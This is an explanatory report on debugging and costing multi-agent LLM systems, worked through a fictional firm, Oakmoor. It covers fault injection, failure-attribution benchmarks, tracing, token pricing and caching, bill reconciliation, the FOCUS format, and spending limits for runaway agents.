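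The researchers tested it on a small demonstration with one planner and one coder, and on ChatDev, an existing system in which several agents design, write and test software. They ran 30 programming tasks on each system, five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 450 runs per system. The conditions were no fault, a one-second delay to the first model request in the planning phase, and a one-second delay to a message between agents. They measured how much each delay lengthened the whole run.

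| System | What the researchers delayed by one second | Mean extra time (seconds) | Median extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model request | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model request | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In the demonstration, a one-second delay added about a second. In ChatDev it added far more time, which the researchers attribute to the delay cascading through many later messages and model requests.

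That may be right, but it calls for some caution because the median slowdown was much smaller than the mean. A minority of very slow runs must account for most of the total. Which delay does more harm even depends on whether means or medians are compared. A pause doesn't alter the text that a model receives, so an extra minute suggests that the agents took a different route, perhaps with another round of review. Agents also take different routes across identical runs, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation. Counting the model requests in each trace would help to separate the two.

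These results cover only delays and running time, so they don't show whether the software was worse. The tool can also drop or shorten messages, and make tools time out or return garbled output. Shortening messages would be the most useful test for Oakmoor. Ruth could cut the sentence about the courier from a plan and see whether any later step caught the omission.

### Which agent caused the failure?

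Researchers have tried to describe failures in a standard way and to locate them automatically. MAST, a taxonomy published in 2025, sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and weak or missing checks of the result. Oakmoor's failure fits more than one type, because the planner didn't pass the whole specification to the coder and the tests didn't check the courier's file. A company can use the taxonomy to count its failures, and if most are in the third group, it should write better tests. The taxonomy doesn't identify which step went wrong in a particular run.

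Finding that step is called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. In Oakmoor's trace, that is span 4, where the planner left out the courier. The coder's edit caused the visible damage, but the coder was following the plan.

Researchers score an attribution method by step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which it picks exactly the right step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it picks the right agent. Picking the right agent is easier. A method that picked span 12 would get credit for naming the planner, even though it had the wrong step. With only two agents, random guessing would name the right one half the time.

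The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

Results have improved since then, but less than hoped. *DeFA* (2026) repeated one of the original methods with three models. The method gives a model the log one step at a time and asks whether the decisive error has occurred yet. It named the right agent in 41–47% of runs and the exact step in 22–27%. In about 60% of runs, it came within three steps of the error. That could save time in a run of a hundred steps, because an engineer could start with the named step and the three on either side. It would help less with Oakmoor's trace, where those seven spans would be more than half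 the total.

Newer methods do better by tracking how an error spreads from step to step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method had higher step accuracy than the others it tested on both parts of the benchmark, and that this advantage held up relatively well in longer logs. Step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method.

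The papers use different tests, so there is no single best score for 2026. *DeFA* combines the two parts of Who&When, while the error-propagation study reports them separately. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer to the task from every method, which is closer to real work because an organisation investigating a failure often doesn't have that answer.

The benchmark is also dated. Its runs came from agents built on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and current agents probably make different mistakes. A successor, Who&When Pro, is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only those that then failed.

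This gives the labels a firmer basis than a person's judgement, because the inserted error was shown to turn a success into a failure. But an error planted by a researcher may not look like one an agent makes, and it can leave clues to its location. *BLADE* removes the benchmark's metadata because that metadata reveals where the errors are. A method that scores well on planted errors may not do as well on Oakmoor's logs.

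For now, automatic attribution is a reasonable way to decide which part of a long log to read first, but it is not accurate enough to decide which supplier should pay for the damage.

### From a trace to a cause

A trace records the order of events and, if the settings allow, their content. It can show that the planner wrote its plan before the coder made the edit and that the plan omitted the courier, but not that a complete plan would have prevented the failure, since the coder might have changed the shared function anyway.

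Ruth could test whether the omission mattered by running the work again with only that changed. She could take a copy of the code from before the edit, add the missing sentence to the plan and restart from span 6. Because agents vary from run to run, she should do this several times with the corrected plan and several times with the original. If the courier's file broke in nine of ten runs with the original plan and one of ten with the corrected one, she could be fairly confident that the omission mattered. Such a test is easy for a code change but much harder for an agent that emailed customers, unless the company has a test system that doesn't deliver the emails.

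Even then there may be more than one answer. Suppose Ruth keeps the faulty plan but tells the coder to check every use of a function before changing it, and the file survives. The coder's original instructions were then also a cause, just as the plan was. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. In practice, Oakmoor needs to know which fix would prevent the most failures of this kind. That might well be a test of the courier's file, and neither agent was asked to write one.

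Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The coder, for example, might have written that changing the shared function was safe because only the order page used it. This explanation is a good lead, but the model generated it in the same way as the rest of its output, and it may not reflect what drove the edit. Some tools reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that infers it from the agent's inputs and outputs. An investigator should treat the result as another model's hypothesis and check it against the files and the tool calls.

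Finally, the trace may not exist. Storing every span is expensive for a large company, so many systems keep only a sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a month, one in 2,000 fails in a particular way, and it keeps 1% of traces at random. About 50 runs will fail this way each month, and there is a 60% chance that the company keeps none of their traces.

Choosing which traces to keep more carefully helps only in part. If the choice is made at the start of a run, the outcome isn't yet known. Under OpenTelemetry, the details that should be available at that point include the operation, the supplier and the requested model, none of which reveals how the run will end. Some systems wait until the end and keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long, but the run that broke the courier's file logged no error and took no longer than usual. Oakmoor has few enough runs to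 keep all their traces. A larger company could keep every trace for a few weeks, so that complaints have time to arrive, before deleting any.

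## How are tokens counted and charged to the right person, agent and task?

At the end of the month, Oakmoor's finance team gets an invoice for tokens and has to work out who used them and on what. This is hard because tokens have different prices and one instruction from Ruth can set off requests by several agents on several accounts.

### The kinds of token on a bill

Suppliers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and much less for text it has read recently. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes four separately priced categories for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output. Reasoning is a fifth category but has no separate price.

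| Kind of token | What it covers | Price relative to fresh input | Example price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | New text the model reads | 1 | $3.00 |
| Cache write | New text the supplier also stores for reuse | 1.25 (kept 5 minutes) or 2 (kept 1 hour) | $3.75 or $6.00 |
| Cached input (cache read) | Stored text the model reuses | 0.1 | $0.30 |
| Output | Text and tool calls the model writes | 5 | $15.00 |
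| Reasoning | Working the model writes before its answer | Same as output | $15.00 |

*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), an account of agent costs at the ride-hailing company Uber, gives these caching multipliers. The $3 and $15 are assumptions for the examples below.

At these prices, an agent that reads 10 million cached tokens costs $3, and an agent that writes one million tokens costs $15. A report that showed only the total number of tokens each agent used would make the first agent look more expensive.

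Reasoning tokens are easy to undercount because the user may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Cached tokens are easy to count twice because some suppliers' interfaces include them in the input figure and then list them again underneath, while others list them separately from input. Anyone combining data from two suppliers should first check how each one reports cached tokens.

### Why input dominates

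A short formula gives the total input when the harness resends the whole prompt with each request. Suppose an agent starts with *s* tokens of context and each step adds *a* more. The first request reads *s* tokens, the second reads *s* + *a*, the third *s* + 2*a*, and so on. Over *k* requests, the starting context contributes *ks* tokens. The additions contribute *a* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*k* − 1)), which makes the total:

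*ks* + *ak*(*k* − 1)/2

With *s* = 10,000, *a* = 2,000 and *k* = 50, the input totals 500,000 + 2,450,000, or 2.95 million tokens. If the model writes 400 tokens per request, it outputs only 20,000 tokens over the whole run.

Bai and colleagues describe input growth as exponential, but the formula contains *k* squared, so the growth is quadratic. Even so, this makes one long run much more expensive than two short ones.

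The starting context matters too, because its tokens are counted again on every request. At Uber, agents with more than 100 tools installed began each session with 50,000–70,000 tokens of tool descriptions, whether or not anyone used the tools. Adding 60,000 tokens to *s* in the example would add 3 million tokens to the total, doubling it.

Bai and colleagues ran agents built on eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question that required reasoning about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current, but newer agents also resend their context.

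### What caching does to the price

In the 50-request run, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million input tokens are new: 10,000 in the first request and 2,000 in each of the next 49. If caching works perfectly, the agent writes each of these to the cache once and reads the other 2,842,000 from it at a tenth of the normal price.

| | No caching | 5-minute cache | 1-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $8.85 | – | – |
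| Cache writes | – | $0.41 | $0.65 |
| Cache reads | – | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $9.15 | $1.56 | $1.80 |

The same tokens would cost nearly six times as much without caching. Even with caching, cache reads are the largest part of the cost, although a cache-read token costs a fiftieth as much as an output token. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, where cache reads accounted, on average, for the most tokens and the most money in every phase of the work. In the one run they traced step by step, the cost of cache reads rose smoothly, and the jumps in cost came when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote something long.

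The 5-minute cache is cheaper in the table, which assumes that Ruth never pauses long enough for the cache to expire. If she leaves her session for ten minutes just before the last request, the supplier will have deleted the cached text, and the agent has to write 106,000 tokens to the cache again instead of reading them. This adds $0.37 and brings the total to $1.92, more than the 1-hour cache would have cost.

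For this reason, Uber moved its engineers' interactive sessions to the 1-hour cache and kept the 5-minute cache for sub-agents, which do short tasks without pauses. Two sessions that use the same number of tokens can therefore cost different amounts because one engineer took more breaks.

### Finding out why the bill changed

Medisetty breaks Uber's spending into six terms:

total cost = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

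A turn is one user instruction and everything the agent does in response. Suppose a company has 20 users, each running 5 sessions of 8 turns in a week. Each turn takes 12 requests, and each request uses 40,000 tokens. That comes to 384 million tokens, or about $307 at an assumed average price of $0.80 per million.

The formula holds whenever every term is a ratio of totals, because each denominator cancels the numerator of the term before it. It fails with medians, which dashboards often show. The formula is useful because growth in different terms calls for different responses. For instance, more users may be good news, but more requests per turn could mean that agents are struggling to find things.

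The last term needs the most care because it is an average over every kind of token and every model, so it can rise even when no supplier has raised a price. In the 50-request run, the average was $0.52 per million tokens with the 5-minute cache and $3.08 with no caching. A cheap model can also need more tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

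Uber also divides each change in cost among its causes, such as more users, more requests per user and longer requests. Medisetty correctly says this leaves nothing unexplained, but the shares depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the 20 users become 30 and the 40,000 tokens per request become 60,000, which raises the bill by $384. If the analyst calculates the effect of the new users first, they account for $154 of the increase and the longer requests for $230. If the analyst starts with the longer requests, the two figures swap. Either order is defensible, but it should stay the same from month to month.

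Uber reports that its weekly agent users grew sevenfold between February and August 2026 and their requests grew 9.4-fold, so requests per user rose by about a third. Total spending has been roughly stable since April. For a fair comparison, Uber also tracked one model throughout, and that model's cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak. The company made many changes in the same period, so the figures don't show how much each one saved.

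The first term also fits some agents badly. Nobody uses Oakmoor's nightly report agent in the sense that Ruth uses hers, and a growing share of Uber's sessions start automatically. For those agents, Uber tracks the cost per result, such as a merged pull request or code review, and a measure of quality, such as how often engineers later undo the change. Microsoft illustrates why in a demonstration with an invented bank, where a new version of the fraud agent raised the cost of a case from about 10 cents to about 40, but the analysts who used its work noticed no difference.

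### Four sources that rarely agree

An organisation can get token figures from its model supplier, its agents, its gateway or its invoices.

| Source | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage and cost interface | Tokens by model, kind and key | The people and tasks behind a shared key |
| Telemetry from the harness | Tokens by run, step and task | Lost data, other programs' requests, discounts |
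| Gateway | Requests from every agent that passes through it | Requests that go around it |
| Invoice | The amount owed | Agents and tasks |

Usage records often disagree. The Next Web reports that the travel company Priceline was already seeing differences between its vendors' usage reports and its own data. Microsoft lists the same complaint from teams that run agents, where engineers and finance staff begin each review by arguing about whose numbers are right. Both sets of numbers are often correct because they measure different things.

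Subscriptions are the most obvious case. If Deniz pays a flat $40 a month for a coding agent, the harness may still multiply his tokens by the list price and show $95. That figure is useful for comparing tasks, but Oakmoor doesn't owe it. Many office products also bundle AI into the price of a seat. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology spending, points out that the vendor then chooses the model and handles the token cost. There may be no token figures to collect.

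Retries cause smaller gaps. If a gateway gets no answer in time and resends a request, the supplier may process and charge for both copies, while the harness receives one answer and logs one request.

Shared keys make it hard to tell who used which tokens. If three engineers use one key, the supplier can report the key's exact total but not how much each engineer used. Batches cause a similar problem. Suppliers give a discount of around 50% for requests that can wait, so teams submit requests from several products together. According to tianpan.co's *FinOps for Tokens* (2026), a product that contributed 80% of a batch can then appear to have contributed the same amount as one that contributed 2%, unless the batching software records each one's share.

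Telemetry arrives within seconds, while an invoice covers a whole month, which may end at midnight in another time zone. The supplier can also correct the figures for a month it has already closed.

How easily a company can assign AI costs depends on how it buys AI. In a comparison, the FinOps Foundation rates costs from a model supplier's own interface as highly difficult to allocate. It rates costs from a cloud company's model service as moderately difficult, because these appear in the existing cloud bill. With some vendors' tools, the customer sees only what the vendor exposes and cannot label individual requests. Other tools let the customer supply its own API key, so the usage appears in the customer's account with the model supplier, where the customer can label it.

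A gateway can label everything that passes through it. But it slows each request slightly and needs upkeep, as FinOps Weekly's *Changing of the FinOps Guard* warns, so it may not be worth it for a company as small as Oakmoor.

### Reconciling them

The invoice is the best authority on how much money the company owes, and the telemetry is the best guide to what the money bought. To reconcile them, someone has to start with the invoice and account for each difference on the way down. Suppose Oakmoor's engineers all use models from one supplier and send most of their requests through a gateway:

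| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Invoice | $500 |
| Three subscriptions | −$120 |
| **Supplier's usage interface** | **$380** |
| Requests from an old key that bypasses the gateway | −$40 |
| **Gateway** | **$340** |
| Extra copies of requests the gateway retried | −$18 |
| Runs whose telemetry never arrived | −$12 |
| **Harness telemetry** | **$310** |

It is best to compare tokens before dollars, one kind at a time. If the tokens match and the dollars don't, the likely cause is a discount or an out-of-date price list. If cached input is too low and fresh input too high by the same amount, the two systems are classifying input tokens differently.

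Some spending will usually remain unexplained. A separate line called "unallocated", with an owner who has to reduce it, keeps this spending visible. Spreading it over the teams in proportion to their known use would hide the old key's $40 in everyone's budgets. The $40 is also a security finding, because somebody is using a key that should no longer exist.

### Charging a chain of agents

When an agent hands work to another agent, part of the cost moves with it. In the trace of the courier fault, Ruth's planner passed the work to a coder on another platform, and the coder used 71% of the input tokens. If each platform reports only its own account, those tokens are charged to "coder" and Ruth's ticket appears to cost less than it did.

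*The Harness Effect* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses roughly four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents roughly 15 times as many. It adds that the popular frameworks for building such systems don't measure this multiplier for each task.

The remedy is to give every request in the chain four labels:

- the person or schedule that started the chain
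- the job, meaning the first run in the chain
- the task, such as a ticket number
- the agent that made this particular request

The person, run and ticket stay the same as work passes from one agent to another, and only the agent label changes. The coder's requests would carry Ruth's name, the planner's run and the ticket, with "coder" as the agent. Finance could then group the same requests by ticket to find the cost of the fix, or by agent to see whether the coder is expensive. Both breakdowns add up to the same total, because each request appears once in each.

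Not every label has to be sent with each request. The planner's harness can record once that a trace identifier belongs to Ruth and a certain ticket, and the billing report can look up the rest. If the coder's platform drops the trace identifier, the planner has to put the ticket number in the request itself. Either way, software should set the labels from the login or the schedule, since a model asked to copy a ticket number will occasionally make a mistake.

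Tokens also have to be priced by the model used for each request. Uber runs sub-agents on a cheaper model by default, so applying the main agent's price to their tokens would overstate the cost.

No person starts each run of a scheduled job, so its cost should go to the owner listed in the agent inventory. For the nightly report, that is the head of sales. The cost of Tomasz's abandoned fix should go to him because he started it, even though the support agent wrote the ticket. The labels would show that Oakmoor paid twice only if Ruth had also put her work under that ticket, but she started from a conversation instead.

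Some costs have no single correct owner. Suppose Ruth's and Tomasz's agents begin with the same 10,000 tokens of company instructions on the same account. The first agent to start pays the price of 12,500 fresh input tokens to write the instructions to the cache. If the other starts within five minutes, it pays the price of 1,000 to read them. According to tianpan.co, a gap like this reflects only the order in which the requests arrived. Charging everyone an average rate for shared text is fairer and removes the incentive to wait for a colleague to go first.

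Commercial products can do part of this accounting. By November 2026, Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, labelled model charges with the project, the agent's name and the deployment (the customer's own copy of a model service). Labels identifying who was behind a request were in private preview. Microsoft has also announced a separate product that traces spending from services and agents to the models they use.

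A company that uses a finished agent from an outside supplier may not be able to trace how the agent uses its tokens. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates the tokens a caller can see from those an agent uses internally on model calls, tools, summaries and retries. According to the paper, users of products such as Codex and Claude Code may not learn how the total breaks down. Oakmoor could charge such an agent's total to a ticket, but it couldn't tell how much of it went on failed attempts.

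### A common format for the bill

Even well-labelled bills are hard to combine if every supplier uses its own columns. FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, is an open format that gives the columns standard names and meanings. Cloud companies adopted it for charges such as storage and computing time, and the FinOps Foundation has set out how AI charges fit into it. The cache reads from the 50-request run might look like this:

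| FOCUS column | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceCategory | Broad type of service | AI and ML |
| SkuId | Supplier's code for the thing sold | coder-model-cached-input |
| ConsumedQuantity | Amount used | 2,842,000 |
| ConsumedUnit | Unit of use | Tokens |
| BilledCost | Charge on the invoice | $0.85 |
| Tags | Customer's own labels | team: web; agent: agent-0001 |

The format can give each kind of token its own code, which keeps prices separate that a single total would mix. In a Microsoft example published in May 2025, input to one version of GPT-4o cost $292.77 and output cost $23.40. Dividing each cost by its quantity gives the price actually paid per token.

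Other columns help with reconciliation. ListCost and ContractedCost show the charge before and after a negotiated discount, which often explains why a harness's cost figure differs from the invoice. ChargeCategory separates purchases, such as a subscription, from usage. ChargeClass marks corrections to a closed month. Another group of columns records how the supplier divided charges that several users share.

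FOCUS is a format for bills, though, and a row normally covers an hour or a day of use, not one request. Oakmoor can use it to see what the web team's agent cost on Tuesday. To find the cost of a single ticket, Oakmoor would have to join the row to its own telemetry or persuade the supplier to accept a tag for each task. Someone also has to apply the tags, because a billing format can't fill in missing names.

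Microsoft's *Who Ordered All These Tokens?*, published in August 2026, offers a pattern for naming AI spending in FOCUS. It begins with a finance chief asking how much the company spends on Microsoft's Copilot and how much on its own agents. Answering that requires both a standard set of columns and labels that identify the responsible agent.

Not every supplier provides data in this format. The FinOps Foundation says that several public clouds and the data company Snowflake already report AI use in tokens, and that AI specialists such as Nebius are adopting the specification. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the release of version 1.4 in June.

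The Linux Foundation launched the Tokenomics Foundation on 4 August 2026 to set standards for measuring the cost and value of AI. Estrada (2026) reports about 30 initial members, including IBM and JPMorgan Chase. The new foundation's plans include common definitions of input, output, reasoning and cache tokens, and better reporting of token costs in FOCUS 1.5 and later versions. The founding members named at the launch did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, whose systems produce much of the data that the standard would cover.

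Customers seem to want better data from their suppliers. In the Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026), a survey with 472 responses, 23% asked suppliers for clearer and more detailed data and only 4% for lower prices. People who answer a survey from a body that promotes cost measurement probably care about measurement more than most. By then the foundation also offered a certificate in the subject, but the token reporting planned for FOCUS was added to its published list of future work only in August.

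## Why does agent spending run out of control, and what stops it?

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had spent $1.8 million trying to use Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to link authors' details to the right product listings. According to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), the project went 860% over budget, nobody noticed for five months, and the system failed.

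An overrun of 860% implies a budget of about $190,000. If Amazon spent the money evenly over the five months, that budget ran out after about 16 days, so checking spending against the budget even once a month would have revealed the problem. Either nobody checked or nobody had the figures. Amazon may well have lacked the figures, since a senior employee told the Financial Times that it was hard to work out what anything related to AI cost.

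Neither TechSpot nor PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* identifies what went wrong in the code. At the internal meeting where staff heard about the project, senior engineers called such mistakes "catastrophically expensive" and said similar ones in conventional software were "trivially cheap". A conventional program that repeats a step by mistake mostly wastes a little computer time, but if each repetition calls a model, the company pays for the tokens every time.

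The meeting also covered two smaller overruns. A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries ran up $134,000 before anyone caught it more than two weeks later. Amazon told PYMNTS that this was "cherry-picking small, isolated examples". The cases show how large a mistake can grow before anyone notices, but not how often that happens.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, argues that the batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would have caught the overrun. That seems doubtful, because they make each request cheaper but don't alert anyone when a project is over budget. At half the price, this project would still have cost nearly five times its budget. TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are now working on automatic limits and real-time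 tracking, which are closer to what was missing. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that AWS has also announced new cost controls for customers of Bedrock, its model service.

### How far can anyone predict the cost of a run?

A budget is only as good as the estimate behind it, and an agent's costs vary even when the task stays the same. In their study of 500 programming problems, Bai and colleagues report that runs on one problem can differ by a factor of 30, but also that the most expensive run typically costs about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, took five problems from the same benchmark, ran an agent built on the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times and found a spread of only 1.34. The three figures measure different things:

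| Spread | What it measures | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | The largest gap in tokens between two runs on the same problem | Bai and colleagues |
| About 2 times | The most expensive of four runs compared with the cheapest, averaged over all the problems | Bai and colleagues |
| 1.34 times | How far a run typically falls from the average of 15 identical runs | Smékal |

If a task typically costs $1.00, a spread of 1.34 means that about two-thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. In a group of four such runs, the most expensive would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the doubling that Bai and colleagues reported. So the studies roughly agree about ordinary runs.

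Ordinary variation of that size would almost never produce a thirtyfold gap. Some runs must go wrong more drastically, although the thirtyfold figure may also include runs by different models. Smékal's runs could not go as far wrong because each one stopped at 120 steps or $4. A budget of about twice the typical cost covers most runs of a familiar task, but stopping the rare extreme run requires a hard limit.

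New tasks are harder to budget for. The benchmark includes experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer, but these estimates are only loosely related to token use. Bai and colleagues found that 11% of the problems rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

Each agent also inspected the code and forecast its own token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to guess too low. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the work. A low forecast is therefore not good evidence that a task will be cheap, though a high one may be a good reason to ask for approval first.

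A trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal used four tasks to learn which descriptions and reasoning settings tend to be expensive, then ran a fifth task once, for about $0.11, to gauge its general cost. Predictions for that task's other settings were then typically off by 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of settings. The method suits a job that will run many times, such as Oakmoor's nightly report. It helps less with a fault like Ruth's, because a trial run that succeeds has already fixed the fault.

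Users have some control over the average cost. When Smékal cut a full task description to a short account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by about 30% on average, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the average cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56. No description made the runs more consistent. The spread in dollars grew with the average cost, so the cheapest settings were the most predictable. Smékal tested only five tasks and one model, so the percentages are a rough guide.

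### Do expensive runs produce better work?

More expensive runs mostly aren't more accurate. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that the agents were going back over the same work. But an agent in difficulty will both spend more and fail more often, so the result doesn't show that a smaller budget would have been harmless.

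The agents were also bad at giving up on problems they couldn't solve. Most used more tokens per problem on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. Newer models may stop sooner, but an organisation would still be unwise to rely on an agent to decide when its own run is wasting money.

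### Spotting a wasteful run before it ends

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, tested whether software could spot wasteful runs from the log while they were still going. They count computation as wasted if the run doesn't end in a usable answer supported by evidence. Their categories of failure are execution failures, loops, evidence failures, runs that end without an answer, and cost waste. The warning signals include:

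- the same action repeated, or two actions alternating
- several searches or pages in a row that add no new sources or facts
- a streak of tool errors
- an answer with no evidence behind it
- a shrinking budget while little new information is coming in.

Checking for these takes little compute because it doesn't require another model. The researchers tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require web searches and other tools. In their system, an orchestrator directed a search agent and an agent that ran code. Each run could take at most eight orchestrator steps and had a soft limit of 25,000 tokens.

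The system produced what it considered a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in the other 67. Of the failed runs, 56 triggered at least one warning, and those runs spent an average of 58% of their tokens after the first warning. In one of them, the agents looked up the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem, repeated the search and then kept reopening the same pages, and every one of these calls succeeded.

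The study's counts imply that 27 of the 98 usable runs also triggered a warning, so stopping every run at its first warning would have cut short 56 failures but lost 27 usable answers. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using a warning to change the agent's approach or prompt a closer check instead. Some of those 27 answers may have been wrong, though. When the researchers had a model grade 30 of the usable answers against the benchmark's own, it marked only 12 correct.

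They also tested their advice on ten questions, telling the system to vary its searches or open its sources after certain warnings. The share of tokens spent after the first warning in failed runs fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% comes from a single run, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the advice works. In the main test, the cap of eight steps probably caused some of the failures, and the runs averaged about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, far fewer than a long coding run uses. A company would have to set thresholds from its own logs.

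### How quickly each control acts

Suppose Oakmoor's report agent develops a fault at 02:00 on Sunday, 1 November. It normally costs about $1 a night, but now it repeats the same query and spends $12 an hour until something stops it.

| Control | When the agent stops | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Tuesday, 1 December, 09:00, when finance reads it | About $8,700 |
| Email alert at $30, the agent's monthly budget | Monday, 2 November, 09:00, when someone reads it | $372 |
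| Monthly cap of $200 for the agent's owner | Sunday, 18:40 | $200 |
| Limit of $2 for each run | Sunday, 02:10 | $2 |

The alert goes out at 04:30 on Sunday, but nobody acts on it for more than a day. It would work better if it also went to someone on call who had permission to stop the agent. An alert based on hourly spending could go out sooner, since $12 an hour is far above normal for this agent.

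The owner's cap works even when nobody is awake, but it takes effect late and stops too many agents. Once the report agent has used up the head of sales's $200, every other agent charged to that person stops too.

A spending limit on each run acts fastest, provided it covers sub-agents. Otherwise an agent with a $2 limit could start ten sub-agents that each spend $2. A limit per run doesn't stop a job from starting too often, so scheduled jobs also need a limit on runs per hour.

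The limit has to leave room for ordinary variation in cost. If the report's cost varies as much as a typical task in Smékal's study, a limit of twice the usual cost would interrupt about three normal runs a year. Tighter limits can stop runs that would have succeeded. Smékal at first stopped runs after 60 steps, which cut off 112 of them, disproportionately those with sparse task descriptions. With a limit of 120 steps, 108 of the 112 finished successfully.

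A run that stops early has still cost money, and it may leave a database half updated. It is usually better to pause the agent before its next action, save its work and ask the owner whether to continue.

### When several agents share a limit

Many systems check a spending limit before each request but add the cost only after the reply arrives. One agent can exceed the limit by at most the cost of one request, but the possible overspend grows with the number of agents making requests at the same time.

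Suppose 200 agents share a limit of $100 a day and a typical request costs $0.03. When the total stands at $99, all 200 agents check it, find that it is under $100 and send a request. The total reaches $105, an overrun most companies could tolerate.

A delay in updating the spending total makes this much worse. If the total is always five minutes out of date and each agent sends four requests a minute, the agents send another 4,000 requests after their actual spending reaches $100. Those requests cost $120 and bring the day's total to $220.

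The remedy is to reserve money before each request, much as a hotel holds an amount on a guest's card. A gateway could do it like this:

1. It calculates the most that the request could cost. At the prices used earlier, a 60,000-token prompt with a reply of at most 5,000 tokens costs no more than $0.30.
2. It subtracts $0.30 from the remaining budget and sends the request. If less than $0.30 remains, the request has to wait.
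3. When the reply arrives, the gateway calculates the actual cost, perhaps $0.03 because the supplier had cached most of the prompt, and returns the other $0.27 to the budget.

With $1 left, three of the 200 requests go ahead and 197 wait. Once the three replies arrive, $0.91 is left and three more requests can go ahead. The agents slow down near the limit but don't cross it.

The gateway must check the budget and subtract the reserved amount in one indivisible step, or two agents could reserve the same money. If a request times out, the gateway should hold the reservation until it can confirm whether the supplier charged for the request. The gateway can't control spending on requests that bypass it, or on fees for paid tools unless it reserves money for those too.

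### How many companies can stop a runaway agent?

Plumb reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, published in August 2026, in which 21% relied only on monitoring after the fact, such as logs, and could not cut off spending in real time. Another 30% used the caps or throttling built into their agent platforms, 25% had built their own gateway controls, and about a quarter sent work to cheaper models.

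The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each company gave one answer. If so, the 21% may understate the share of companies without a cut-off. Sending work to a cheaper model slows a runaway agent's spending but doesn't stop it, and some of the companies that gave this answer may have no cut-off either. If none of them did, the share without a cut-off would be about 46%.

The 21% also represents only about 22 companies, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The respondents were engineers, product managers and directors describing their own controls, and nobody tested whether those controls worked. Company size made little difference. Among companies with at least 10,000 employees, 18% relied only on after-the-fact monitoring, compared with 23% of smaller ones.

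### Uber's budget

Uber initially encouraged its staff to use AI tools such as Claude Code as much as possible and ranked software engineers by usage on leaderboards, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). By April it had used up its AI budget for all of 2026. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, found this unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

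Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month in token spending on each AI coding tool. An engineer who reached the limit on one tool could keep using another. Willison, who quotes Bloomberg's early June report on the policy, calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States.

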